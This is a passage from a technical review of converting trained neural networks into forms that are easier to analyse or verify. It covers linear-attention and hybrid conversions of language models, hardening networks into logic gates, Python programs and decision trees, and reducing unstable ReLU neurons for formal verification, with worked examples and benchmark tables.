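The matrix S and the vector z are the layer's *state*. Their sizes depend on the lengths of φ(k) and v but not on the length of the text.

Suppose φ leaves vectors unchanged and the values are single numbers. The first token has key (1, 0) and value 10, and the second has key (0.6, 0.8) and value 20.

1. After the first token, S = (10, 0) and z = (1, 0).
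2. The second token adds (12, 16) to S and (0.6, 0.8) to z, so S = (22, 16) and z = (1.6, 0.8).
3. The query (1, 0) reads out 22/1.6 = 13.75.

Weighting the two values by 1 and 0.6 gives the same answer, 13.75, and softmax gives 14.0. But if the query is ten times as long, softmax puts 98% of its weight on the first token and outputs about 10.2, while linear attention still outputs 13.75 because the factor of ten cancels. Lengthening the query can therefore single out one token under softmax but not under this version of linear attention.

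An exact φ exists, since exp(q · k) = 1 + q · k + (q · k)²/2 + …, but it is infinitely long. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) found that the singular values in the attention modules of Qwen3, an open language model, shrink almost exponentially, which suggests that a short φ could approximate it closely. The choice of φ matters a lot. According to *Flexformer* (2026), approximations that equal the exponential on average badly degraded a 125-million-parameter model, whereas features trained to reproduce the original attention weights nearly recovered its performance.

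Newer modules can also erase. *Gated DeltaNet*, which several of the conversions below use, updates its state by

S_t = α_t(I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ)S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

The decay α_t scales down the whole state, and the term with β_t removes part of what was stored under the new key before writing the new value. *State-space models* such as Mamba-2 belong to the same family. Linear attention is the special case in which the old state carries over unchanged.

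### Matching first, then swapping

Many later conversions follow the pattern of MOHAWK, a method from 2024. *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2026) describes MOHAWK's three stages, which rely on the fact that attention and a recurrent module can both be written as a matrix M that mixes information across positions.

1. Train each new module so that its mixing matrix is close to the original's, by minimising ‖M_original − M_new‖.
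2. Train each new block so that its output is close to the original block's, by minimising the squared distance between them.
3. Copy over the MLPs, normalization and embeddings, then train the whole network to match the original's predictions.

In the first two stages every layer receives its input from the original network, so all the layers can train independently.

In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) first copy the query, key, value and output weights into the new modules. They then train the modules to match the original model's attention outputs for 100 million tokens and its predictions for another 250 to 700 million, and finish by training on longer texts. Matching the mixing matrices first brought no benefit. Without the output-matching stage, the loss levelled off at a higher value, and further training didn't lower it. Starting the attention weights from random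 values was worse than copying them but worked surprisingly well, which fits their view that most factual knowledge is in the MLPs.

Training layers independently worked badly when Subramaniam and colleagues converted GPT-2 into a recurrent network. RADLADS probably does better because it matches outputs directly, which rules out rotated copies that later layers can't use, and because its new modules are much more similar to attention.

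Copied weights don't determine the new decay and write gates, so *Taylor-Calibrate* (2026) sets these from statistics of the original's attention. It reaches the same level of recovery with 4.9 to 9.2 times fewer tokens. *Attention to Mamba* (2026) converts in two steps, first replacing softmax attention with learned linear attention and then using those weights to initialise a Mamba-based module. Most of the other conversions make the matching gradual but swap all the chosen layers together, so this one is closer to a path through intermediate architectures.

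Matching layers can also lower the loss without restoring the model's abilities. *Stuck on "A"* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model with 21 of its 28 attention layers replaced. Layer matching cut the loss from 9.48 to 4.13 nats, but accuracy on a four-option exam stayed at 25%, which is chance. The damaged model answered "A" 81% of the time, often even after the researchers moved the right answer to another letter.

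### Scores before and after

The table shows conversions that removed all softmax attention. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%, and LAMBADA tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. Each pair of scores lists the original model first. The 2024 figures come from Goldstein and colleagues' comparison.

| Conversion | Original model | Training tokens | MMLU (%) | LAMBADA (%) |
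|---|---|---|---|---|
| MOHAWK (2024) | Phi-1.5, 1.3B | 3–5 billion | 41.8 → 24.2 | 53.4 → 50.1 |
| The Mamba in the Llama (2024) | Llama 3, 8B | 20 billion | 63.9 → 45.2 | 72.2 → 43.9 |
| LoLCATs (2024) | Llama 3, 8B | 40 million | 66.6 → 23.8 | not published |
| Llamba (2025) | Llama 3.1, 8B | 12 billion | 68.0 → 61.0 | 73.0 → 69.4 |
| RADLADS (2025) | Qwen2.5, 7B | 350–700 million | 71.7 → 68.2 | 69.6 → 68.4 |
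| RADLADS (2025) | Qwen2.5, 72B | 350–700 million | 83.4 → 77.5 | 75.1 → 75.4 |

Two of the 2024 conversions fell to chance on MMLU. These rows somewhat understate what The Mamba in the Llama and LoLCATs can do, because both work better with some softmax attention left in. The Mamba in the Llama scored 55.7% on MMLU with half its attention layers kept. LoLCATs keeps softmax within a sliding window of recent tokens, and that version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 67.7%, down from 78.8%. LoLCATs has also converted the largest model, with 405 billion parameters. However, *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) notes that LoLCATs' only long-context test, finding a passkey in 8,000 tokens, fails unless the conversion trains on that task.

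By 2025, conversion lowered scores on short tests only slightly. Bick, Katsch and colleagues (2025) report in *Llamba* that their 8B model averaged 68.8% over eight benchmarks, compared with 69.4% for the original. Some of the converted model's score may come from new learning, since the last part of training used a 70B model as the teacher. Converting the 72B model with RADLADS cost less than $2,000.

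Losses are much larger on harder tests. In a 7B RADLADS conversion, accuracy fell from 85.9% to 61.4% on school mathematics problems and from 79.9% to 50.0% on programming problems. On RULER, a set of long-context tests, a converted model scored 16.5% at 16,384 tokens, where the original scored 69.7%. Longer reasoning also helped the converted model less. Doubling the response limit to 2,048 tokens raised Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics benchmark from 41.4% to 59.9%, but the converted model's score rose only from 25.9% to 27.6%.

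### Counting the bits

*Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) uses a counting argument to prove that a model with a fixed-size state cannot reliably copy sufficiently long texts. After reading a text, the model must produce its copy from the state alone, so a state with N possible values allows at most N different copies. There are Dᴸ possible texts of L tokens from a vocabulary of D, so the chance of copying a random one perfectly is at most N/Dᴸ. A model whose state has fewer than L log₂D − 1 bits therefore fails more than half the time.

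A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits. A random token from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries log₂50,000 ≈ 15.6 bits, so the state can hold about 2,050 such tokens. Ordinary text is more predictable and needs fewer bits per token. Softmax attention does not have this limit because its memory grows with the text.

Trained models fall far short of this bound. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, trained small linear-attention models to copy random tokens from a vocabulary of 4,096, so each token carried 12 bits. The models copied about one token for every 30 numbers in the state, although thirty 32-bit numbers have enough bits to store 80 tokens. In a related task, recalling which value went with which key, capacity grew in proportion to the size of the state and hardly depended on the number of parameters.

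Even so, a single layer of the size used in their language models could recall 3,442 out of 4,096 pairs from a 16,000-token text. Capacity alone is therefore unlikely to explain why converted models do so badly at a few thousand tokens. Lindqvist and Orvieto suggest that training is the cause. In their sample of web text, only 1.7% of tokens completed a rare token pair that had appeared earlier in the same text. On those tokens, linear models had a loss 0.12 to 0.22 nats higher than a softmax model's, which adds only 0.002 to 0.004 nats to the overall average. Closing this gap would therefore do little to reduce the average loss that a conversion minimises, and perplexity hardly reflects it.

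Their copying experiment supports this explanation. After ordinary pretraining, a linear model given a 2,048-token passage to repeat predicted 56% of the tokens correctly, compared with 95.4% for a softmax model. Fine-tuning on copying raised the linear model's accuracy to 99.8%, even at 4,096 tokens, with no change to its state. The same fine-tuning cut its accuracy on text it hadn't already seen from 49.4% to 22.4%. Milder training, which repeated some sentences in the training text and gave more weight to tokens that benefit from distant context, closed the gap on distant recall but slightly reduced general performance. These models were linear from the start, so it is not yet known how well this training would work in a conversion.

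### Why hybrids keep some attention

The alternative is to keep softmax attention in the heads that matter most for retrieval. Bick, Xing and Gu switched off each head of Llama 3.2 1B in turn and measured how much worse the model became at looking up values in a list. They kept the most important heads and replaced the rest with recurrent ones. With no attention heads left, the converted model matched the original on tests of knowledge but had 49% of the original's average score on retrieval-heavy tests. Keeping 10 of the 512 heads raised this to 95%, and raised accuracy on the lookup task from 13.2% to 99%.

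These heads perform retrieval in two steps. Given a list with lines such as "scallops: 50", a *gather* head collects the contents of each line at the line break. An *aggregate* head then finds the line break that matches the question and retrieves the number. With these heads in place, the recurrent state could shrink to an eighth of its size with limited loss, so part of the larger state had apparently been compensating for missing retrieval.

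Most hybrids keep some attention layers whole and replace the rest, so it matters which layers are kept. *Priming* (Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) replaced half the attention layers of Qwen3-8B. At 128,000 tokens, the hybrid had 89% of the original architecture's recall score when it kept the layers that mattered most for long-context tasks, compared with 41% when it kept evenly spaced layers. *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models* (2026) selects the layers using only 20 million tokens.

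*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (Raje, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) keeps every fourth attention layer and replaces the rest with Gated DeltaNet. The converted model is first trained to match the original's layers and predictions, as usual. In an added stage, it generates text and the original scores every token. Earlier methods train only on fixed texts, so the model never learns to recover from its own mistakes once they have entered its state. The generated texts start at 512 tokens and double in length whenever the mismatch with the original stops improving, up to 32,000. Like other adaptive schedules that wait for the model to recover before each step, this one responds to training progress, but it changes text length instead of architecture.

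The next table gives their results and their tests of earlier conversions. The retrieval score is the average over tests of finding facts hidden in texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, and the mathematics score is the average over six benchmarks. Zebra-Llama and HypeNet are earlier hybrids.

| Converted model | Softmax attention kept | Retrieval (%) | Mathematics (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADLADS, 7B (QRWKV6) | none | 100.0 → 0.1 | 49.0 → 10.6 |
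| Llamba, 3B | none | 94.1 → 0.7 | 30.5 → 14.3 |
| Zebra-Llama, 8B | some | 99.8 → 67.9 | 36.0 → 21.6 |
| HypeNet, 5B | some | 99.9 → 58.0 | 58.5 → 6.4 |
| Raje and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 9 of 36 layers | 99.9 → 100.0 | 81.1 → 67.6 |
| Raje and colleagues, MiMo-7B | 9 of 36 layers | 97.0 → 97.7 | 77.3 → 72.2 |

Each conversion took 3 billion tokens. The perfect retrieval score slightly overstates the model's ability, because the last training stage included similar synthetic retrieval tasks. The mathematics results are more convincing evidence for the new stage. The Qwen model solved 33.3% of the problems in a hard 2024 competition after 400 million tokens of this stage, compared with about 17% after the same amount of training on fixed texts. The near-zero scores at the top of the table may also depend on the test format, since Goldstein and colleagues' newer RADLADS model could find a passkey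 in texts of up to 8,000 tokens.

Keeping more attention layers and training for longer nearly eliminates the loss in performance. Chattopadhyay and colleagues' 32B hybrid, with half its attention layers replaced, scored 3.8 points higher than the released Qwen3-32B on reasoning benchmarks. It was within about 1% of a Qwen3-32B given the same extra training, which is a fairer comparison. Their 8B conversions used up to 150 billion tokens, fifty times as many as Raje and colleagues'.

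Benchmarks of this kind could miss other changes. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (2026) warns that converting a model using web text may weaken the instruction-following and alignment behaviour it learned after pretraining, and calls this a common shortcoming of existing conversions to hybrids. An auditor who converted a model to study those behaviours might find that the conversion had altered them.

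### Is a recurrent model easier to analyse?

A recurrent layer stores everything it carries forward from earlier text in a single state of fixed size, so analysts know where to look for that information and where to intervene.

It also lets researchers use tools from control theory, the study of systems that evolve step by step. One is the *Hankel rank*, the size of the smallest state that can reproduce a linear system's behaviour exactly. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use it to explain why some attention layers are hard to convert: a layer with a high Hankel rank needs more memory than a small state provides. But in practice they choose layers by their measured importance on long-context tasks.

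A verifier could use the recurrence to prove a bound on the state that holds for texts of any length. Suppose each step multiplies the old state by a decay of at most a, with a below 1, and adds at most c to any entry. Then no entry can exceed c/(1 − a). For c = 1, the limit is 10 when a = 0.9 and 1,000 when a = 0.999, and there is no limit when a = 1. But good memory requires a decay close to 1. Lindqvist and Orvieto traced the poor copying of two gated modules to channels that never learned to retain nearly all of their information. Those modules copied 67% and 49% of 4,096 random tokens, compared with 91% for plain linear attention. This shows how readable the gates can be, but it also means that the models with the best memory would give a verifier the weakest bounds.

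Removing softmax also does not make the layer linear in its input. The query and the state both depend on the text, so the layer still multiplies two input-dependent quantities, which Shi and colleagues found hard to verify. In Gated DeltaNet, the matrix that multiplies the state also depends on the text, and errors in a verifier's bounds could grow with every step. Classical theory for linear systems applies exactly only if the gates are held fixed, which limits the analysis to one text at a time.

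The state is hard for a person to interpret mainly because it mixes everything together. In the two-token example, replacing the first token with two tokens that both have the key (0.5, 0) and have values of 5 and 15 leaves S and z unchanged, so a person cannot tell the two histories apart by inspecting the state.

An analyst who still has the text can do better. Goldstein and colleagues point out that many recurrent modules have an implicit attention matrix. Leaving out the strength of each write, the weight that position i gives to position j is

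A_ij = q_iᵀ G_i ⋯ G_{j+1} k_j

where G_t is the matrix that multiplies the old state at step t. In the two-token example these weights are 1 and 0.6 before normalization. So there is an attention pattern to inspect after all, though computing it for every pair of positions gives up the speed advantage. The weights can also be negative, which makes them harder to read than softmax weights.

This matrix would allow a direct comparison between the converted model's attention and the original's, but the most successful recipes aren't designed to preserve the attention pattern. Goldstein and colleagues gained nothing by matching it. Chattopadhyay and colleagues improved long-context results by up to 7.9% when they matched only the final hidden states instead of those at every layer. They suggest that a recurrent layer must be able to develop representations that suit it. Allowing this helps performance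 but weakens any claim that the converted model works in the same way as the original.

Old mechanisms can still survive a change of architecture. Goldstein and colleagues also converted an 8B Qwen3 model to Softpick, a variant of softmax designed to prevent attention sinks. The converted model scored about as well as the original but kept its attention sinks. An architecture that discourages a behaviour when a model trains from scratch won't necessarily remove it from a model that has already learned it.

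The ten-head hybrid is the most useful of these results for interpretability. Bick, Xing and Gu found that the gather and aggregate patterns were concentrated in the heads they had kept, so someone studying retrieval would have ten attention patterns to examine instead of 512. Those heads also started from their original weights, so they are more likely than the new recurrent modules to work the way the original model did.

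## Hardening soft networks into trees, programs and logic gates

A network with sparse or recurrent attention still computes with real numbers. A more drastic conversion produces a discrete form, such as a decision tree, a Python program or a circuit of logic gates, which people can read as rules and a verifier can check case by case. Gradient descent can't search for a discrete form directly, because a choice between options such as AND and OR has no gradient. Researchers therefore usually train a *soft* network, which mixes the options, and gradually harden it until each mixture is a single option.

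### Lowering the temperature

Suppose a component has three options, with learned scores z = (2, 1, 0). Softmax with a *temperature* T gives option i the weight

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

and the component outputs the weighted average of what the three options would output. *Temperature annealing* lowers T towards zero during training. The last column of the table gives the slope of the first weight with respect to its own score.

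| T | First option | Second option | Third option | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 0.22 |
| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.0005 |

At T = 0.1 the component puts nearly all its weight on the first option. The slope is p₁(1 − p₁)/T, and as T falls, 1 − p₁ shrinks much faster than T, so the gradient vanishes and training can no longer correct a wrong choice. If two options have equal scores, the slope instead grows as T falls. It is 0.25/T, which is 25 at T = 0.01, so a tiny update can flip the choice.

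### Hard choices with soft gradients

With annealing alone, the network makes no fully hard choices until training is over. Alternatively, one option can be picked at random at each step, with the softmax weights as probabilities. This is done by drawing a number u between 0 and 1 for each option, computing the *Gumbel noise* g = −ln(−ln u), adding it to the option's score and taking the highest total.

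Taking the highest total has no useful gradient, so *Categorical Reparameterization with Gumbel-Softmax* (2016) replaces it with softmax((z + g)/T). This is still a mixture whenever T is above zero. *Straight-through* training goes further by using the hard choice to compute the network's output and the soft mixture to compute the gradient. The network then trains in the form in which it will run, but the gradient belongs to a slightly different function. (The random gates on attention edges need a similar approximation.)

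*Beyond ReinMax* (2026) explains that a lower temperature T makes this gradient less biased but noisier. *Improving Discrete Optimisation Via Decoupled Straight-Through Estimator* (2024) therefore uses two temperatures, a low one for making choices and a high one for gradients, so that options that aren't currently chosen still receive updates.

### Logic gates and the discretization gap

In a *differentiable logic-gate network*, each neuron has two inputs and learns which of the 16 possible Boolean functions to apply to them. During training, the neuron outputs a softmax-weighted mixture of all 16, with AND(a, b) computed as a · b and similar formulas for the rest. After training, each neuron keeps only its most likely gate.

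Suppose a neuron is 60% AND and 40% OR, and its inputs are 1 and 0. The soft neuron outputs 0.4, but rounding turns it into an AND gate, which outputs 0. Later neurons were trained with 0.4 as an input, so their outputs may be wrong too. The resulting change in the network's performance is called the *discretization gap*.

Making every neuron more certain doesn't necessarily close the gap between the soft network and its rounded version. Gerlach (2026) proves this in *Task-Aware Discretization of Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* by adding up the outputs of 100 neurons, each 99% "always 0" and 1% "always 1". The soft total is 1, but every neuron rounds to 0, so the hard total is 0. If the right answer needs a total of 1, the soft network is perfect and the rounded one is wrong, even though switching a single neuron to "always 1" would fix it. The failure is just as bad with 10,000 neurons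 that are each 99.99% certain.

In practice the gap can be much smaller. In *Mind the Gap*, Yousefi, Plesner and colleagues (2025) trained 12-layer logic-gate networks on CIFAR-10. Rounding lowered accuracy by about three percentage points, and deeper networks had larger gaps. Training with Gumbel noise and straight-through gradients reduced the gap by 98% and was up to 4.5 times faster. They argue that the noise steers training towards flat regions of the loss, where rounding does little harm. Their proof uses an expansion in 1/T, where T is the temperature, so it is least accurate at low temperatures, where the effect should be strongest. However, the curvature they measured did fall as T fell.

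Gerlach also compared ways of fixing the gates before the end of training. In one network, rounding the gates only at the end gave 64.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and fixing them all two-thirds of the way through gave 66.4%. Fixing them one by one, each when a gradient estimate predicted that this would lower the loss, gave 66.3%. So fixing gates early helped, but doing it gradually was no better than fixing them all at once. Fixing each gate only once its uncertainty was low gave 64.1%, which fits the finding that a gate's uncertainty was a poor predictor of the damage from rounding it.

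A small gap is also weak evidence that the discrete network performs well. *ResoLUT* (Fojcik, Mikalauskas and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best network built only from gates and trained from scratch reaches 86.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, with 61 million gates. Ordinary image classifiers exceed 96%.

### Transformers that turn into Python

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, trained small transformers that convert exactly into Python code. The conversion is possible because of constraints on the architecture:

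- The residual stream is a list of named variables, and each component writes a new variable instead of adding to a shared vector.
- Each attention head reads one variable as its query, one as its key and one as its value.
- A head matches each query value to one key value and copies from the nearest position that fits. Another kind of head counts the matching positions.
- Each MLP reads two variables and works as a lookup table.

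Training used Gumbel noise and lowered T from 3.0 to 0.01. The researchers then took the most likely option for every choice and wrote out each head as a function made of if-statements. In one demonstration task, the model receives a string such as "a1b2b2a" and must give the number that followed the last letter when it appeared earlier (here, 1). In the learned program, the first head copies the previous token to each position. The second head finds a number preceded by the current letter and copies it. The program made no errors on the test set.

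Seven other tasks, such as sorting and reversing, had inputs of at most 8 or 16 tokens. The programs exceeded 99% accuracy on five of them, and reached 98.4% on a counting task and 75.7% on ranking tokens by frequency. When the researchers increased the maximum length and vocabulary from 8 to 16, the programs' accuracy fell more than that of standard transformers, and in the hardest setting the gap was more than 50 points. But a program did better than a standard transformer at labelling names in news sentences, scoring 76.1 on F1 (a combined measure of precision and recall) compared with 70.5.

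Poor training seems to explain much of the loss on harder tasks. The target architecture can express a simple, correct program for reversing strings of up to 16 tokens, but training from random weights reached only about 24% accuracy. When Friedman and colleagues set the attention heads and the MLP's inputs by hand and let training learn the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9%. When they left just the second head's choice of variables to training, accuracy was 14–20%.

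These figures count each output token separately, which makes the programs look better than they are. Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, retrained such models and also counted how often the whole answer was right. Their best initial program for frequency ranking got 82.9% of tokens right but only 16.5% of complete answers. For addition, the figures were 75.1% and 2.7%.

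Lee and colleagues also found a far larger discretization gap than the one in logic-gate networks. Early in one addition run, the soft model gave the complete answer 90.5% of the time, but the program extracted from the same weights did so only 14.2% of the time. The temperature was still high, so the soft model could rely on mixtures that no program can express. Further annealing helped the model adapt, but it finished at 56.1%, well below the soft model's peak.

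Readable code did help Lee and colleagues find and fix errors. One program, which counts how often each value occurs, scored 100% on its test set but output "six" for seven copies of the number 4. The code counted to seven correctly, but the training data had no example with the answer seven, so the program had no label for it. After they added examples with larger counts, all five retrained models were correct on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven values.

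All of these models were constrained transformers from the start of training. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) instead starts with trained transformers and recovers short programs from them, written in a language designed to describe transformer operations. It covers only models trained on a single synthetic task and leaves open whether the method works on language models.

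### Trees that imitate a network

Decision trees are an older discrete target for conversion. A tree applies a series of simple tests to the input, such as whether one number exceeds a threshold, and each result leads to another test or a decision.

*Beyond Sparsity* (2017) introduced *tree regularization*, which keeps the network but trains it towards functions that a small tree can imitate. The method fits a tree to the network's own yes-or-no predictions, then measures the average number of questions the tree needs per input. If 70% of inputs need one question and 30% need two, the average is 1.3. Training adds this average to the loss as a penalty, which lowers the network's accuracy somewhat if that makes its tree much simpler.

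Fitting a tree is not differentiable, so a second model is trained to estimate the tree's average path length from the network's weights. This would be hard to scale to a language model, because the estimator would need billions of inputs. The original work applied the penalty during ordinary training, but slowly increasing it on a trained network would make this a continuation method. The network itself stays soft, and the tree is only known to match it on the reference data.

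Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, replace the network entirely. Their method, VIPER, starts with a trained network that controls a game or a machine and extracts a tree that chooses actions in its place:

1. Let the network play, and record each state it visits and the action it chooses.
2. Fit a tree to these examples, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would be costly.
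3. Let the tree play, record what the network would have done in the states the tree reaches, and add these to the examples.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the best tree.

The weight of a state is the difference in expected future reward between the network's choice and the worst possible action. If the two actions are worth 10 and 0 in one state and 10 and 9.9 in another, the first state counts 100 times as much. A small tree can then use its few splits for the states where the choice of action matters most. Letting the tree play during training is also important, because its mistakes lead to states that the network would never have visited. On-policy attention conversion applies the same idea by having the converted model generate text for the original to score.

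VIPER's trees had fewer than 1,000 nodes, about a tenth as many as those from the earlier method it builds on, and got perfect scores on three tasks. The researchers proved a different property for each:

- In Atari Pong, they proved robustness to small changes in the input.
- In a simplified Pong with one paddle, they proved that the player never loses.
- In cart-pole, where a moving cart balances a pole, they found a region of starting states from which the system always settles at its goal, using a polynomial approximation of the physics.

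For simplified Pong, they proved that a ball starting in the top half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, so the paddle never misses it. When they first attempted the proof, they found a counterexample, even though the tree had a perfect score in play. They fixed the problem by making the paddle slightly longer.

These proofs don't cover the original network, which might fail in states where the tree succeeds. The trees also have few inputs. Simplified Pong has five (the ball's position and velocity, and the paddle's position), and even the Atari version uses such quantities instead of pixels. A tree that tests one pixel or one word at a time would probably need to be enormous.

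### Turning trained networks into logic

Two papers from November 2026 come closer to gradual conversion of a large network. Fojcik and colleagues convert ResNet image classifiers one layer at a time, starting from the input. Each new layer compares its inputs with fixed thresholds to get bits, passes these bits through small trees of four-input lookup tables, and counts how many of the output bits are 1. This count, rescaled, replaces the old layer's output.

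While a new layer trains, the converted layers before it stay frozen and the original layers after it keep training. The loss combines the task, the original model's predictions and the old layer's output. Straight-through gradients let the lookup tables stay hard throughout training, so they have no discretization gap. The researchers use the original model's weights and activations to choose which bits each tree reads. Choosing them at random instead lowered accuracy by 15.6 points.

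*How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* fine-tunes two six-layer language models to classify short texts, then converts them from the last layer back to the first. Each token has one of a limited set of states, and a small table gives the attention score for each pair of query and key codes. Logical rules then set the token's next state.

| Original model | Target | Test | Original | Converted |
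|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | lookup tables | CIFAR-10 | 96.8% | 95.6% |
| ResNet-56 | lookup tables | CIFAR-100 | 83.4% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-56 | lookup tables | ImageNet, 64 × 64 pixels | 58.3% | 53.7% |
| DistilGPT2 | logic circuit | emotion in tweets | 74.7% | 67.7% |
| BERT, first 6 layers | logic circuit | emotion in tweets | 80.0% | 71.1% |

The ResNet results are far better than any achieved by logic-gate networks trained from scratch, which is good evidence that starting from a trained model can help to reach a discrete solution. However, Fojcik and colleagues prepared their original networks for conversion by adding noise during training and limiting how many channels could feed each output, so a network trained without these steps might convert less well. Errors also build up with depth. On ImageNet, the accuracy loss grew from 2.5 points at 20 layers to 4.6 at 56.

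The language results are weaker than they appear, because counting which words occur in a tweet gives about 64% accuracy. The circuits agreed with their originals on 71% of tweets for DistilGPT2 and 75% for BERT. Part of the disagreement is deliberate, because *How to Turn an Attention Neural Network into an Interpretable Hard-Logic Predicate* fits the circuit only to examples the original classified correctly. This raised DistilGPT2's accuracy by about two points in one run, but it also makes the circuit a poor guide to why the original makes mistakes.

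### When a program is too long to read

Discrete forms make individual decisions easy to trace. The DistilGPT2 circuit classifies a tweet that begins "So exhausted I could cry" as "sadness", using votes from 61 conditions. One of the strongest conditions is that attention selects a word from a group containing "exhausted", "feeling" and "alone". A balanced tree with 999 nodes reaches any decision in about nine tests.

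Understanding everything the program might do is much harder, because the same tree has 500 leaves. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that VIPER's deeper trees are too large for a person to work through. Some of that size may be avoidable, because *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) found that VIPER's trees are not the best possible for their size.

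Transformer Programs reach the same limit on toy problems. After Friedman and colleagues removed unreachable and repetitive code, their best programs were 160 to 892 lines long. Lee and colleagues studied two frequency-ranking programs, each with more than 2,000 lines and 96 attention and MLP components. They could explain particular errors but couldn't recover either program's full algorithm. In one case the code counted the number 4 correctly, but the final classifier, which still uses real-valued weights, turned that count into a wrong answer. The largest converted ResNet has 23 million lookup tables, far more than anyone could read, and its designers wanted fast hardware rather than an explanation.

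Making a network more readable can also make it less accurate. A version of the DistilGPT2 circuit that also expresses attention as explicit rules scored 56.4%, worse than counting words.

These conversions would be harder for language models. The text circuits choose between two to four classes, whereas GPT-2 chooses among 50,257 tokens at every step, and nobody has yet extended the circuits to generating text. Lee and colleagues' hand-written solution for frequency ranking suggests how fast a discrete form can grow. Its lookup table has roughly Nⱽ entries for N positions and V possible tokens, which is about 260,000 for 8 positions and 6 tokens but 2 × 10¹⁹ for 16 positions and 16 tokens. A general method would have to find a smaller solution, if one exists.

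Hardening only part of a model may be more realistic. When only BERT's last layer was converted to logic, the model agreed with the original on 91.6% of examples, averaged over five tasks, compared with 76.1% when all six layers were converted. An analyst would get readable rules for the final step of each decision, but the states those rules refer to would still come from an ordinary network.

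## Converting networks so that a verifier can handle them

A network can be verified without being converted into a set of rules or logic gates. In a ReLU network, most of the difficulty comes from unstable neurons, which are on for some inputs in the region being checked and off for others. Conversions for verification are meant to reduce the number of unstable neurons and leave the rest of the network as it is.

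### Bounds and cases

A small network, adapted from an example by Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, shows how a verifier works:

y = ReLU(x + 2) + ReLU(½ − x), with x between 0 and 1

Suppose the question is whether y always exceeds 2.2. Bound propagation in its simplest form goes as follows:

1. The first neuron's input lies between 2 and 3, so the neuron is always on and outputs 2 to 3.
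2. The second neuron's input lies between −½ and ½, so the neuron is unstable and outputs 0 to ½.
3. The sum therefore lies between 2 and 3.5.

The lower bound of 2 is too weak to answer the question because it combines the two neurons' lowest outputs, which no single input produces together. The first neuron's output is lowest at x = 0, and the second's is lowest only when x is at least ½.

The verifier can now split the problem into two cases. When the second neuron is on, x is at most ½ and y = (x + 2) + (½ − x) = 2.5. When it is off, x is at least ½, so y = x + 2 is at least 2.5. In both cases y exceeds 2.2, so the property holds.

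Modern verifiers often avoid a split by using linear functions of the input as bounds instead of fixed numbers, as *Clip-and-Verify* describes. ReLU(z) is never less than z, so y is at least (x + 2) + (½ − x) = 2.5, and the verifier needs only one pass. In deep networks these linear bounds become loose too, so the verifier goes back to splitting.

Each unstable neuron can double the number of cases, so U unstable neurons can produce up to 2^U cases. Cutting U from 20 to 10 reduces this maximum from 1,048,576 to 1,024. The total number of neurons matters much less. Xiao and colleagues expect a network with 1,000 neurons, 100 of them unstable, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 neurons, all of them unstable.

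### Training neurons to stay on one side of zero

Xiao and colleagues add a penalty to training that discourages unstable neurons. If l and u are the lower and upper bounds on a neuron's input, the penalty is

−tanh(1 + l · u)

The product l · u is negative exactly when the bounds have opposite signs. The second neuron above, with bounds −½ and ½, has a penalty of −0.64. Moving its bounds to ½ and 1½ would lower the penalty to −0.94. For a neuron with bounds −3 and 3, the penalty is close to its maximum of 1 and its gradient is almost zero, so the penalty probably acts mostly on neurons that are already close to stable.

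The networks were trained from scratch with a fixed weight on the penalty. Starting from a trained network and slowly raising that weight would make the method a gradual conversion.

The main measure is *verified accuracy*, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and the verifier proves robust within a time limit. On handwritten digits, where each pixel could change by up to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, sparse weights helped even more than the penalty. A network with ordinary adversarial training (training on perturbed images chosen to cause errors) had a verified accuracy of 19%, and the verifier took about 50 minutes per image. Encouraging small weights, deleting the smallest ones and removing ReLUs that rarely switch raised verified accuracy to 91.6% and cut the time to 6.4 seconds. Adding the stability penalty raised it to 94.3% and cut the time to 0.5 seconds. Together,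 these changes lowered ordinary accuracy only from 99.2% to 98.7%.

The results were weaker on the harder CIFAR-10 photographs. With perturbations of up to 8/255 per pixel, the penalty raised verified accuracy from 7.1% to 20.3% but lowered ordinary accuracy from 50.7% to 40.5%. Accuracy under a strong attack also fell, from 31.3% to 26.8%. An attack can find only some of a network's failures, so accuracy under attack is an upper limit on true robustness, while verified accuracy is a lower limit. The network may well have become less robust even though the verifier could prove more about it. Xiao and colleagues attribute the gain in verified accuracy mainly to the verifier finishing more often within its two-minute limit.

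### Replacing unstable neurons with linear ones

*Linearity Grafting* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) starts from a trained network, so its method is a conversion in the full sense. It replaces selected ReLUs with linear functions ax + b, with a and b learned separately for each neuron. This resembles the slope-straightening that made a small network readable, but the slope doesn't have to be 1. A grafted neuron has no bend, so it can't be unstable in any region.

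The method has four steps:

1. Train the network adversarially.
2. Rank the neurons by how many images they are unstable on, and by how much they matter to the output (estimated from gradients).
3. Replace neurons that are often unstable but matter little.
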